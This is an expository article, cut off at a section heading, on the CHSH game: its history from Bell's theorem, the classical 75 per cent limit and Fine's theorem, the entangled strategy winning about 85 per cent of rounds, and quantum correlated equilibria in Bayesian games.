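# The CHSH game and the strategic games with quantum advantage built from it

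## The game, its players and the ideas needed to follow it

In the CHSH game, two players cooperate but cannot talk to each other. Each receives a random bit and answers with a bit, and a fixed rule decides whether they both win or both lose. The game is named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, whose 1969 paper proposed the experiment it is based on. Players who share entangled particles can win about 85 per cent of rounds, while players without them can win at most 75 per cent. Physicists were first interested in this gap because it bears on what kind of theory can describe nature. Economists and physicists have since built other games from the CHSH game, including some whose players want different things, and have asked whether entangled particles can support an equilibrium that ordinary advice cannot.

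### The rules, and four sample rounds

A referee tosses two fair coins to choose two bits, x and y, so that the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 each come up a quarter of the time. Alice learns x and Bob learns y. Game theorists call what a player privately knows before acting the player's *type*, so x is Alice's type and y is Bob's. Alice then chooses an action a, which is 0 or 1, and Bob chooses an action b in the same way. They win if

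a XOR b = x AND y.

XOR gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. AND gives 1 only when both bits are 1. So the players must give different answers when both types are 1, and the same answer in the other three cases.

The rules are public, including the probabilities of the types, and the players may meet beforehand to agree on any plan. They may not communicate once they receive their types. Watrous (2025) compares them to suspects questioned in separate rooms in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*. He also describes a stricter version in which the players are so far apart that a signal at the speed of light would arrive after the game is over.

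Suppose Alice and Bob agree that Alice will always play 0 and Bob will play the bit he receives. Here is one round for each pair of types.

| x | y | a | b | To win, the actions must | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | match | win |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | match | loss |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | match | win |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | differ | win |

The pair loses one of the two rounds in which Bob receives a 1. He has the same information in both, so he plays 1 in both. Alice always plays 0, so the pair loses when x = 0 and wins when x = 1. If Bob played 0 instead, they would win when x = 0 and lose when x = 1. Alice knows x and could vary her action with it, but she does not know y, so her change would also lose a round that the pair now wins. The next section proves that every plan of this kind loses at least one round.

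### From a laboratory test to a game

In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Two particles that have interacted can give closely correlated results even when they are far apart, and the three physicists concluded that the particles must carry extra properties, later called hidden variables, that the theory leaves out. Bell (1964), in *On the Einstein Podolsky Rosen Paradox*, put this idea into mathematical form and added a requirement of locality, meaning that what an experimenter does to one particle cannot affect the result of a measurement on the distant one. He then showed that no local hidden-variable theory can reproduce all the statistical predictions of quantum mechanics. The paper got little attention at first, and Garisto (2022) counts fewer than a dozen citations in its first six years.

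Bell's proof also had a practical defect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) explains, it assumed that two experimenters who measure along the same direction always get exactly opposite results. Real equipment can only come close to this. Clauser (2024), in *Experimental proof that nonlocal quantum entanglement is real!*, calls the 1964 inequality untestable. The 1969 inequality drops the assumption. Each experimenter has two possible measurements, which makes four combinations, and in any local hidden-variable theory a certain sum of the four correlations is at most 2. Quantum mechanics predicts a sum above 2 for suitable measurements, so an experiment could refute either quantum mechanics or local hidden-variable theories.

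Clauser recalls that a senior theorist at Columbia told him no decent experimentalist would go to the trouble of doing the experiment. He did it anyway, with Stuart Freedman at Berkeley in 1972, using pairs of photons from calcium atoms, and reports that the results violated the inequality by 6.3 standard deviations. He shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics with Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger for this line of work.

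Watrous points out that the 1969 paper described an experiment, not a game, and he credits the mathematician Boris Tsirelson, who also proved the quantum limit, with first describing it as a game. The form now in general use comes mostly from the computer scientists Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, first written in 2004. They came to the subject through interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions two provers who cannot confer, and they studied what happens when the provers share entanglement. They present their examples as old ones that physicists knew as thought experiments.

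Cleve and colleagues gave a useful translation between the two fields. A Bell inequality corresponds to an upper limit on how often players can win without entanglement, and a violation corresponds to a quantum strategy that beats the limit. They also defined the class of *nonlocal games* by the probabilities of the players' types and the rule for which actions win. Changing either one gives a new game.

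*Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2017) reports that several game theorists discovered the CHSH game independently, decades after physicists did. As a result, the fields use different names for the same things. Physicists call x and y measurement settings and a and b outcomes. Computer scientists call them questions and answers, and game theorists call them types and actions.

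### Qubits, measurements and entangled pairs

A *qubit* is a physical system with two states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty, which physicists write as |0⟩ and |1⟩. The polarisation of a photon is an example. Unlike an ordinary bit, a qubit can also be in a weighted combination of the two. In general the weights are complex numbers whose squared absolute values add up to 1, but the CHSH game needs only real weights, and then one can picture the state as an arrow of length one in a plane. An arrow at angle θ stands for the state

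ψ(θ) = cos θ |0⟩ + sin θ |1⟩.

An arrow at 0 degrees is |0⟩ and an arrow at 90 degrees is |1⟩.

To measure the qubit, an experimenter picks a direction α. The result is 0 or 1, where 0 corresponds to an arrow along α and 1 to an arrow at right angles to it. The *Born rule* gives the odds: take the overlap (the inner product) between the qubit's arrow and the arrow for the outcome, and square it. The overlap between arrows at θ and α is cos θ cos α + sin θ sin α, which equals cos(θ − α). Therefore

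probability of 0 = cos²(θ − α), and probability of 1 = sin²(θ − α).

Measuring a qubit at 0 degrees along 0 degrees always gives the result 0. Measuring it along 45 degrees gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Measuring it along 22.5 degrees, or π/8 radians, gives 0 with probability cos²(π/8), about 0.854, which is also the best winning rate for the CHSH game.

Measuring a qubit changes its state. The arrow then points along the direction for the result, and the old direction is lost. Suppose the qubit starts at 0 degrees and someone measures it along 45 degrees. The arrow now lies at 45 or 135 degrees. A measurement along 0 degrees, which would have given 0 for certain before, now gives 0 only half the time. So a player with one qubit cannot measure it along two directions and write down what each measurement would have given on the original state. If a player had such a list, with one reliable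 entry for each type, they would be following an ordinary fixed plan.

Two qubits are *entangled* when no description of each one separately adds up to the state of the pair. The standard example is

(|00⟩ + |11⟩) / √2,

where the left digit belongs to Alice's qubit and the right digit to Bob's. A short argument shows that this state does not split into two separate ones. If it did, the weight on |01⟩ would be the product of Alice's weight on 0 and Bob's weight on 1. That product has to be zero, so one of the two weights is zero. But then the weight on |00⟩ or on |11⟩ would vanish too, and neither does.

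Now let Alice measure her half along α and Bob his along β. The overlap between the pair's state and the outcome "0 for both" is (cos α cos β + sin α sin β)/√2, or cos(α − β)/√2. Squaring it gives a probability of ½ cos²(α − β). Turning both arrows by 90 degrees leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "1 for both" has the same probability, and the sum is

probability that a = b: cos²(α − β).

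Watrous obtains the same formula from the rotations each player applies before measuring. When the players measure along the same direction, their results always match. When the directions are 45 degrees apart, the results match half the time, and at 90 degrees they never match. Two people who open sealed copies of the same random bit also match every time, but such copies cannot reproduce the full range of match rates when the players choose their directions later, each knowing only their own type.

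Alice and Bob cannot use the entangled pair to send messages, so a quantum strategy for the CHSH game respects the ban on communication. Bob's chance of a 0 is ½ cos²(α − β) + ½ sin²(α − β), which is one half whatever direction Alice picks, so his result tells him nothing about her type. Physicists call such correlations *no-signalling*. Game theorists call them *belief-invariant*, because they leave each player's beliefs about the other's type unchanged. To play the strategy, Alice and Bob share an entangled pair in advance and agree on a measurement direction for each type of each player. Each then measures and plays the resulting bit, so their chance of winning depends on the four angles they chose.

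### Types, payoffs and equilibrium

In the late 1960s the economist John Harsanyi worked out how to analyse games in which players lack information about one another. In a *Bayesian game* each player knows their own type but only the probabilities of the others' types. Auletta and colleagues describe such a game by its players, their possible types and actions, the probability of each combination of types, and the payoff to each player for each combination of types and actions. A pure strategy assigns an action to every type. If Alice's type and action are each one bit, she has four pure strategies: always play 0, always play 1, copy the type, or flip the type. A player using a mixed strategy picks a pure strategy at random.

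Write P(x, y) for the probability of a pair of types and p(a, b | x, y) for the probability that the players choose a and b when their types are x and y. The table of all sixteen numbers p(a, b | x, y) is the players' *behaviour*. If u(a, b, x, y) is Alice's payoff, her expected payoff is the sum, over all sixteen cases, of

P(x, y) × p(a, b | x, y) × u(a, b, x, y).

Bob's formula is the same but uses his own payoffs. Dice, shared notes and entangled photons affect the result only through the behaviour, so we can compare classical and quantum players by asking which behaviours each can produce.

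In the CHSH game the two players always receive equal payoffs, which makes it a *common-payoff game*. *Nonlocal Teams and Information Structures* (2026) therefore treats it as a problem in team theory, the study of people who share a goal but have different information, and examines how the players' chances of winning depend on who knows what.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. One example in the CHSH game is for Alice and Bob both to always play 0. They then win unless both types are 1, so they win three rounds in four. Bob cannot do better while Alice keeps playing 0. When y = 0, he already wins for certain. When y = 1, he should play 0 if x = 0 and 1 if x = 1, but he does not know x, so either action wins half the time. By symmetry, Alice cannot gain by switching either.

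An equilibrium need not be a good outcome for the players, though. If both players ignore their types and toss private coins, they win half the rounds. This is also an equilibrium, because every strategy wins exactly half the time against a partner who plays at random.

Conflict brings a further difficulty, and the usual illustration is the *battle of the sexes*. Pappa, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Nonlocality and conflicting interest games*, tell it with Alice preferring the ballet and Bob the theatre, though both would rather go out together than apart. There are no types here. The payoffs, with Alice's first, are these:

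| | Bob: ballet | Bob: theatre |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: ballet** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice: theatre** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Going to the ballet together is a Nash equilibrium, and so is going to the theatre together, but each favours one player. A third equilibrium treats the players equally. Each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they meet with probability only 4/9. Each player's expected payoff is 2/3, which is less than the 1 they would get if both went to the other player's favourite.

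Alice and Bob can coordinate by having someone they both trust toss a coin where both can see it. Heads means ballet and tails means theatre. If it lands heads and Bob expects Alice to obey, he gets 1 at the ballet and 0 alone at the theatre, so he goes to the ballet. The same reasoning sends Alice to the theatre on tails. Neither gains by disobeying, so nobody has to enforce the agreement. They always meet, and each gets 1.5 on average. The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 under the name *correlated equilibrium*. The coin is an example of *advice*, a signal that comes to the players from outside the game. The condition that following the advice is each player's best choice is called *incentive compatibility*.

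In a Bayesian game, the source of advice can likewise give the players shared random signals, chosen independently of their types, and the resulting equilibrium is called a *classical correlated equilibrium*. The source can instead give them entangled particles, with each player's type determining which measurement they make. This arrangement is a *quantum correlated equilibrium* if neither player can gain by measuring differently or ignoring the result. A later section describes the wider family of equilibria that includes both.

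Private types are essential to quantum advantage. Auletta and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Shengyu Zhang that quantum advice gives no advantage in games of complete information, which have no private types. In the battle of the sexes, for example, each player has no type to react to and so has only one measurement to make. A source could make both measurements itself and send the players the results as ordinary messages. It cannot do this when types are private, because each player's choice of measurement depends on a type hidden from the source.

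### Three scales for one result

Writers on the CHSH game report results as a winning probability, as the quantity S from the 1969 inequality, or as an average payoff. To get S, recode each action so that 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1. The product of the two recoded actions is then +1 when the actions match and −1 when they differ. Its average for types x and y is the correlation E(x, y), equal to the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch. The *CHSH value* is

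S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

The minus sign stands where the players are supposed to differ. For each of the first three pairs of types the chance of winning is (1 + E)/2, and for the last it is (1 − E)/2. Averaging the four gives

winning probability = 1/2 + S/8.

If the payoff is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average payoff is the winning probability minus the losing probability, which equals S/4.

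| Players | Winning probability | S | Average payoff (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private coin tosses | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Best without entanglement | 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Best with entanglement | 0.854 | 2√2, about 2.83 | 0.707 |
| Every round won | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Quantum players cannot achieve the result in the last row. It belongs to the PR box, an imaginary device that later sections use for comparison.

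Some authors, including Auletta and colleagues, assign a payoff of 1 to a win and 0 to a loss, so the average payoff is the winning probability. This choice does not affect equilibria, because stretching or shifting a player's payoffs does not change that player's preferences, but it does affect how large an advantage looks. An increase in winning probability from 0.75 to 0.854 is a gain of about 14 per cent, but the same improvement is a gain of 41 per cent when measured by S or by payoffs from −1 to 1. Percentages from different papers can be compared only after conversion to the same scale.

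Measured values of S convert in the same way. Pappa and colleagues measured S = 2.645 with a commercial source of entangled photons. Dividing S by 8 and adding one half gives 0.83, the winning probability they report, and dividing S by 4 gives an average payoff of 0.66.

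## Why players without entanglement win at most three rounds in four

We first consider plans that don't involve chance. Without entanglement, such a plan consists of four bits. Alice's action is a0 when her type is 0 and a1 when it is 1, and b0 and b1 are the same for Bob. Four bits allow 16 plans, so one could try them all, but a short proof covers every plan at once.

### Sixteen plans, none of them perfect

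To win every round, a plan has to meet four conditions.

| Types (x, y) | Condition for a win |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | a0 XOR b0 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | a0 XOR b1 = 0 |
| 1, 0 | a1 XOR b0 = 0 |
| 1, 1 | a1 XOR b1 = 1 |

XOR is addition modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. Each bit appears in exactly two of the four conditions, so the bits cancel when we add the left-hand sides, and the total is 0 for any plan. The right-hand sides add up to 1, so no plan can meet all four conditions. Every plan therefore fails for at least one pair of types, and because the four pairs are equally likely, no plan wins more than three rounds in four. *The Mathematics of Entanglement* (2016) gives this proof. Watrous gets the same contradiction by showing that the first three conditions force b1 = a0 = b0 = a1, while the last requires a1 and b1 to differ.

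The sum also shows that the number of failed conditions is always odd, a point that *Explaining Bell Locally* (2024) includes in its version of the proof. A plan loses on one pair of types or on three, never on two. These are the eight plans that lose on only one:

| Alice | Bob | Types on which they lose |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | always 0 | 1, 1 |
| always 1 | always 1 | 1, 1 |
| always 0 | copies his type | 0, 1 |
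| always 1 | flips his type | 0, 1 |
| copies her type | always 0 | 1, 0 |
| flips her type | always 1 | 1, 0 |
| copies her type | flips his type | 0, 0 |
| flips her type | copies his type | 0, 0 |

Reversing all of Bob's answers turns every win into a loss, and doing this to the eight plans in the table produces the other eight. If both players copy their types, for example, they win only when both types are 0.

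Alice and Bob must lose on at least one pair of types, but they can choose which one. If the referee's coins were biased, they would pick a plan that fails only on the rarest pair, and their best winning probability would be 1 minus the probability of that pair. Fair coins make every pair equally likely, which is the worst case for the players.

### Why shared random numbers do not help

Alice and Bob may also use chance. They can carry identical lists of random numbers, or toss private coins after they see their types. A private toss could just as well happen in advance, once for each type, so we can put all the randomness into a single random value r that exists before the round starts. Given r, each player's action depends only on that player's type, which means that the pair is following one of the 16 plans. If q(r) is the probability of r and w(r) is the winning probability of the plan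 that goes with it, then

winning probability = sum over r of q(r) × w(r).

This is an average of numbers that are all at most 3/4, so it is at most 3/4 too.

Randomness can still spread the losses evenly across the pairs of types. If the players use r to pick one of the eight plans in the table, each with equal probability, they win 75 per cent of rounds on every pair of types as well as overall. A referee who knew their method could therefore not lower their chance of winning by choosing particular types. Each player's two actions are also equally likely. Milchtaich (2025), in *Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games*, studies behaviours of this kind, in which the correlation between the players' actions is ρ on three pairs of types and −ρ on the pair where the players should differ. He shows that shared randomness can produce them exactly when ρ is in the range from −1/2 to 1/2. The mixture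 of eight plans is the case ρ = 1/2.

Answering several rounds at once does not raise the average share of rounds won either, because the types from the other rounds only serve as extra random numbers. It can, however, raise the chance of winning every round. If the referee hands out the types for two rounds at the same time, using the all-zeros plan in each round wins both with probability 9/16. Ambainis (2026) reports in *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* that the best possible probability is 10/16. The players can achieve this by answering 0 in both rounds, except that Alice answers 1 in the first round if she receives two 1s, and Bob answers 1 in the second round if he receives two 1s.

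| Outcome, out of 16 equally likely cases | All zeros | With the two exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Win both rounds | 9 | 10 |
| Win exactly one | 6 | 4 |
| Win neither | 1 | 2 |

The average is 1.5 wins in both columns. For n rounds answered together, Ambainis proved that the chance of winning all of them is at most ((1 + √5)/4)ⁿ, or about 0.809 per round, and an earlier construction shows that players can approach this rate. The 75 per cent limit therefore applies to the average share of rounds won, and a test that counts only runs in which the players win every round needs Ambainis's bound when the rounds are answered together.

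### The limit as an inequality

Physicists usually state the limit in terms of S. Recode the four bits of a plan as +1 and −1, as before, and call the results A0, A1, B0 and B1. For a fixed plan, the correlation E(x, y) is simply the product of Alice's number for x and Bob's number for y. Then

S = A0B0 + A0B1 + A1B0 − A1B1 = A0(B0 + B1) + A1(B0 − B1).

Bob's two numbers are either equal or opposite. If they are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. Multiplying by A0 or A1 can change only the sign, so S is +2 or −2 for every plan. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Violating a Bell Inequality*, count eight plans of each kind, and these are the plans that win on three pairs of types and on one. Shared randomness averages over plans, and an average of +2s and −2s stays in between:

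−2 ≤ S ≤ 2.

This is the CHSH inequality. Substituting it into 1/2 + S/8 gives a winning probability between 1/4 and 3/4. The lower limit means that players who tried to lose would still win at least a quarter of the time.

Milchtaich uses an equivalent form that makes the trade-off easier to see. Let d(x, y) be the probability that the two actions differ when the types are x and y. Then S ≤ 2 is the same statement as

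d(1,1) ≤ d(0,0) + d(0,1) + d(1,0).

The players want the left side to be large and every term on the right to be small. But in any fixed plan, their actions differ on an even number of the four pairs. A plan that wins on (1,1), where the actions should differ, therefore loses on at least one of the other three pairs, where they should match.

### The local polytope and Fine's theorem

A behaviour is *local* if the players can reproduce it using shared random numbers and separate decisions. Each of the 16 plans gives a local behaviour in which every probability is 0 or 1, and every other local behaviour is a weighted average of these 16.

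The sixteen numbers of a behaviour make it a point in a sixteen-dimensional space. The weighted averages of the 16 plans form a *polytope*, the general version of a polygon, with the plans as its corners. This polytope has only eight dimensions (Broom, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Bell non-locality in the presence of signaling*). Eight numbers are enough to recover the whole table: Alice's chance of playing 0 for each of her types, Bob's chance for each of his, and the four correlations.

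One can describe a polygon by its corners or its edges, and a polytope by its corners or its flat faces. Players can use the corners to build a local behaviour, and an outsider can use the faces to test whether a behaviour is local. Some faces correspond only to the requirement that probabilities not be negative. The others come from S and three similar sums, each with the minus sign on a different correlation. Each of the four sums must lie between −2 and 2, which gives eight inequalities, the *Bell inequalities* for this setting. The eight plans with S = 2 lie on one face, and the eight with S = −2 lie on the opposite one.

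In 1982 Arthur Fine proved that this test is complete. When two players each have two types and two actions, a behaviour is local if and only if it is no-signalling and satisfies all eight Bell inequalities. Two examples show why the theorem needs all of these conditions.

Suppose Alice always plays 0 and Bob always plays Alice's type. Each of the four sums is then +2 or −2, so the behaviour satisfies every Bell inequality. It is still not local, because Bob has no way of knowing Alice's type. The no-signalling condition rules it out.

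Suppose a device gives each player a fair coin toss, and the two results match except when x = 1 and y = 0. It wins only half the rounds of the CHSH game, and S = 0. But the sum with the minus sign on E(1,0) equals 4, so players who share only random numbers could not imitate the device. A poor score in the game is therefore no evidence that a behaviour is local. The device is a relabelled PR box, and according to *Bell-type inequalities for non-local resources*, one such box lies beyond each of the eight Bell faces.

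The "only if" half of Fine's theorem follows from the derivation of the CHSH inequality. The "if" half is harder. To show that a behaviour is local, one has to find probabilities for the 16 combinations of a0, a1, b0 and b1 that reproduce the table. The table fixes how each of Alice's bits is correlated with each of Bob's, but not how a0 is correlated with a1, since Alice never acts on both types in one round. This leaves some freedom in choosing the probabilities. Halliwell (2014), in *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem*, showed that whenever the eight inequalities hold, some choice makes all 16 non-negative. He simplified the algebra by assuming that each action on its own is a fair coin toss, which he justified for quantum behaviours but not for all others. Fine's own proof does not need this assumption, though it uses a different form of the inequalities that is equivalent under no-signalling.

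The question is older than quantum mechanics. *Contextuality, Complementarity, Signaling, and Bell tests* (2022) notes that George Boole was already looking in 1862 for conditions under which separate probabilities can come from one joint distribution. The question gets much harder as games grow. *All CHSH polytopes* (Pironio, 2014) notes that researchers know thousands of other Bell inequalities but have no complete list for polytopes in general. The CHSH game is small enough for a full answer, and that answer is useful later for designing payoffs.

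### What the limit assumes

Both proofs assume that a0 and a1 each have a value, fixed or random, before Alice learns her type, even though she uses only one of them in any round. Blasiak, Pothos and colleagues (2021), in *Violations of locality and free choice are equivalent resources in Bell experiments*, call this assumption realism. Without it, there may be no set of four bits to add up, and the proofs do not apply. The ban on signalling would still hold, but by itself it allows S to reach 4. Entangled particles can raise S part of the way to 4, because measuring a particle for one type leaves no answer for the other.

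The players must also send no messages. If Alice could send Bob one bit each round, she could send x and play 0, Bob could play x AND y, and they would win every round. If they do this in a share t of rounds and both play 0 in the rest, they win with probability 3/4 + t/4, so they need messages in about 41 per cent of rounds to match the quantum winning rate. Blasiak and colleagues proved that any scheme that keeps realism and lets the types vary freely must use some influence between the players in at least that share of rounds to reproduce the best quantum behaviour.

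Finally, the types must be independent of the advice. Physicists call this *free choice*, because in a laboratory the experimenters choose the measurement settings. If whoever writes the lists of random numbers knows in advance which types the referee will hand out, the lists can contain winning actions. Blasiak and colleagues found that a cheat would need to arrange the types in 41 per cent of rounds to reproduce the quantum behaviour without entanglement or communication, exactly the same share of rounds as a cheat using messages would need.

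For game theorists, the natural way to break this last assumption is to add an adviser who knows the players' types. In an example from Milchtaich, the adviser picks a bit by tossing a coin and tells it to Alice. Bob is given the same bit, unless both types are 1, in which case he is given the opposite one. If both players play the bits they receive, they win every round. Yet each player's bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the types are, so neither player learns anything about the other's type. The 75 per cent limit therefore requires that the adviser not know the types, as well as that Alice and Bob not know each other's.

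## How players with entangled particles win 85 per cent of rounds

Alice and Bob can beat the 75 per cent limit without messages or an adviser who knows their types. Before the round, they share a pair of qubits in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Each player measures their own qubit at an angle that depends on their type and plays the result. Alice measures at 0 degrees if x = 0 and at 45 degrees (π/4) if x = 1. Bob measures at 22.5 degrees (π/8) if y = 0 and at −22.5 degrees (−π/8) if y = 1.

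### The four cases

For this state, the two results match with probability cos² θ, where θ is the angle between the two measurement directions. A small table can therefore show the whole calculation.

| x, y | Alice's direction | Bob's direction | Angle between them | Chance of a match | Chance of a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| 0, 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | 0.854 | 0.854 |
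| 1, 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| 1, 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | 0.146 | 0.854 |

In the last row the players need different answers, so their chance of winning is 1 − 0.146. The exact value comes from the identity cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2. With θ = π/8 this gives (1 + 1/√2)/2, or (2 + √2)/4, which is about 0.8536.

When both types are 1, Alice measures at 45 degrees and Bob at −22.5 degrees. If Alice gets a 0, her qubit's arrow then points at 45 degrees, and so does Bob's, because of their entangled state. His measurement is 67.5 degrees away, so he gets a 0 with probability 0.146 and a 1 with probability 0.854. If Alice gets a 1, Bob's two probabilities are swapped.

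Watrous works out the probability of every pair of answers as well, and these sixteen numbers are the behaviour that the strategy produces.

| Types | a = 0, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 or 0,1 or 1,0 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.427 |
| 1,1 | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.073 |

The first three correlations are 0.854 − 0.146, or 1/√2, and the fourth is −1/√2. That makes S equal to 4/√2, which is 2√2.

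Many physics papers describe the same strategy with angles twice as large, because they use the spin of particles such as electrons. Opposite results correspond to directions 180 degrees apart for spin, compared with 90 degrees for polarisation. Gill's *Statistics, Causality and Bell's Theorem* (2012) puts Alice's directions at 0 and 90 degrees and Bob's at 225 and 135. Gill uses a state that always gives the players different results when they measure along the same direction, so three of his pairs of directions are 135 degrees apart and the fourth is 45 degrees apart. The correlations are the same. He reports that a 1998 experiment in Innsbruck measured S = 2.73 from about 15,000 pairs of particles, which corresponds to winning 84 per cent of rounds.

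### Where the angles come from

Suppose Alice's type is 0, so she wants to match Bob whatever his type is. Bob measures at 22.5 degrees if y = 0 and at −22.5 degrees if y = 1. Alice would match him every time if she measured at the same angle, but she doesn't know y. If she always used one of his angles, she would win every round against one of his types and half the rounds against the other, an average of 75 per cent. Measuring at 0 degrees, halfway between his two angles, wins 85.4 per cent of rounds against both types.

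When Alice's type is 1, she still wants to match Bob if y = 0, but to differ from him if y = 1. She could be sure of matching him in the first case by measuring at 22.5 degrees, and of differing in the second by measuring at 67.5 degrees, which is at right angles to his −22.5. Since she doesn't know y, she measures halfway between the two, at 45 degrees. Bob's two directions are also halfway between the ones he would choose if he knew x.

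The four directions also form a ladder with equal steps: Bob's for type 1, Alice's for type 0, Bob's for type 0, Alice's for type 1. Neighbours on the ladder should match, and the two ends should differ. If the steps have size δ, the ends are 3δ apart and

winning probability = (3 cos²δ + sin²3δ)/4.

At δ = 0 all four directions coincide, and the entangled pair works as a shared coin toss. The players win 75 per cent of rounds, no better than with a fixed plan. At 30 degrees they always win when both types are 1 and win 75 per cent of the time otherwise, for an average of 81 per cent. The slope of the formula is zero when sin 6δ = sin 2δ, and the solution that gives the maximum is 22.5 degrees. The next section proves that no other state or set of measurements does better.

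### Why ready-made answers fall short

Each pair of particles might leave the source with its answers already settled. A simple version of this idea comes close to matching the results of entangled particles. Suppose each pair carries a secret direction, chosen at random, and each particle gives 0 if its player measures within 45 degrees of that direction (or its reverse) and 1 otherwise. The chance that the players' results differ then grows in proportion to the angle between their measurements.

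| Angle between measurements | Results differ: secret direction | Results differ: entangled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0% |
| 22.5° | 25% | 14.6% |
| 45° | 50% | 50% |
| 67.5° | 75% | 85.4% |
| 90° | 100% | 100% |

The two columns agree at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, so secret directions could explain the results of an experiment that used only those angles. The CHSH strategy uses 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, where the columns differ and players with secret directions win exactly 75 per cent of rounds for every pair of types.

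No set of ready-made answers can match the entangled players' results. As the previous section showed, players with such answers can differ at the two ends of the ladder no more often than on the three steps between them put together. Entangled players differ on each step 14.6 per cent of the time, which would limit the ends to 43.9 per cent, but they differ at the ends 85.4 per cent of the time. In a local model, disagreement obeys the same triangle inequality as distance, in which no detour is shorter than the direct route, but disagreement between entangled particles does not have to obey it. Adding triangles together gives a Bell inequality for a longer chain of measurements, and *Effects of white noise on Bell theorem for qudits* (2020) builds Bell inequalities in this way.

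The advantage comes from the square in sin²δ. Small misalignments add little chance of disagreement, but tripling the angle from 22.5 to 67.5 degrees makes disagreement almost six times as likely. The strategy uses small angles when the players' answers must match and the large angle when they must differ.

Entanglement lowers the sum of the players' chances of losing in the four cases. That sum is at least 1 without entanglement, but only 0.586 with the entangled pair. The entangled pair also spreads the losses evenly over the four cases, where a fixed plan puts them all on one. This evenness does not explain the advantage, because the random mixture of eight fixed plans spreads its losses just as evenly.

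Entanglement reduces losses by a larger factor in the *odd cycle game*, which Cleve and colleagues analyse. Alice and Bob claim that they can colour a ring of n points with two colours so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible when n is odd. The referee names a point to each player, either the same point or two adjacent ones, and they must give the same colour for the same point and different colours for adjacent points. Any fixed plan fails on at least one of the 2n equally likely questions, so it loses at least 1/(2n) of the time. Entangled players can spread a total misalignment of 90 degrees evenly across the 2n questions and lose only sin²(π/(4n)) of the time. For n = 3, the best fixed plan loses 16.7 per cent of rounds and entangled players lose 6.7 per cent. For n = 9, the figures are 5.6 and 0.8 per cent. Setting n = 2 in the two formulas gives the CHSH figures of 25 and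 14.6 per cent.

Could players with ready-made answers just get lucky? Gill calculated the odds. He imagines a spreadsheet with one row per round and four columns, for Alice's two answers and Bob's two. In every row, coin tosses decide which of Alice's answers and which of Bob's come to light. Whatever numbers the spreadsheet holds, the chance that the observed S exceeds 2 + η after N rounds is less than

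8 exp(−N(η/16)²).

For S above 2.8 in 10,000 rounds, the bound is about one in nine billion. It depends on the same assumptions as the 75 per cent limit.

### What each player learns

In each row of the behaviour table, Alice gets a 0 with probability 0.427 + 0.073 = 0.5, and so does Bob. If Bob tried to send Alice a message by measuring 1,000 qubits along 22.5 degrees for "yes" or along −22.5 degrees for "no", she would see about 500 zeros either way. They can see the correlation only by comparing their records, which requires ordinary communication, such as a phone call.

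No other choice of state or measurements would transmit the message. Wang, Scarpa and Winter (2026), in *Playing Bayesian games better with separable quantum states*, note that every quantum behaviour is belief-invariant. Quantum theory assigns a matrix to each possible result of Bob's measurement. Whatever he measures, these matrices add up to the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged. Adding over Bob's results gives Alice's odds, which therefore do not depend on his choice of measurement.

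Alice does learn something about how Bob will act. If her type is 0 and she gets a 0, she can be 85.4 per cent sure that Bob will also play 0, whatever his type is. If her type is 1 and she gets a 0, she can be 85.4 per cent sure that he will play 0 if his type is 0, and equally sure that he will play 1 if his type is 1. Because she doesn't know his type, 0 and 1 are equally likely from her point of view in this second case, but she is just as likely to win as when her type is 0.

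### Why a player cannot have both answers

Alice can't find out what she would have played with the other type by measuring the same qubit twice. If she measures it at 0 degrees and then at 45 degrees, the first measurement destroys the qubit's original state, so the second result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and has no connection to Bob's qubit. If she plays the first result when x = 0 and the second when x = 1, the pair wins 85.4 per cent of rounds in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. The average is 67.7 per cent, which is worse than always playing 0 without qubits.

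Two measurements are *incompatible* when no single measurement can give both results with the right odds. Suppose Alice had one device that did give her both answers, a0 and a1, with the right odds. For each pair of values, quantum theory would give the odds for Bob's result in each of his directions. A source could then draw a0 and a1 from Alice's odds, which don't depend on what Bob measures, draw b0 and b1 from Bob's odds given that pair, and send out the four bits as a fixed plan. These plans would reproduce all four correlations, so S could not exceed 2. The same argument works with the players exchanged, so both of them need incompatible measurements to win more than 75 per cent of rounds.

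Milchtaich describes the choice of direction as a choice of which part of the advice to read. A player who reads the part for one type can no longer read the part for the other. This does not hurt the players in the CHSH game, since they want the same outcome. A later section covers games in which a player who knew both parts would have a reason to disobey the advice.

### Do the particles communicate?

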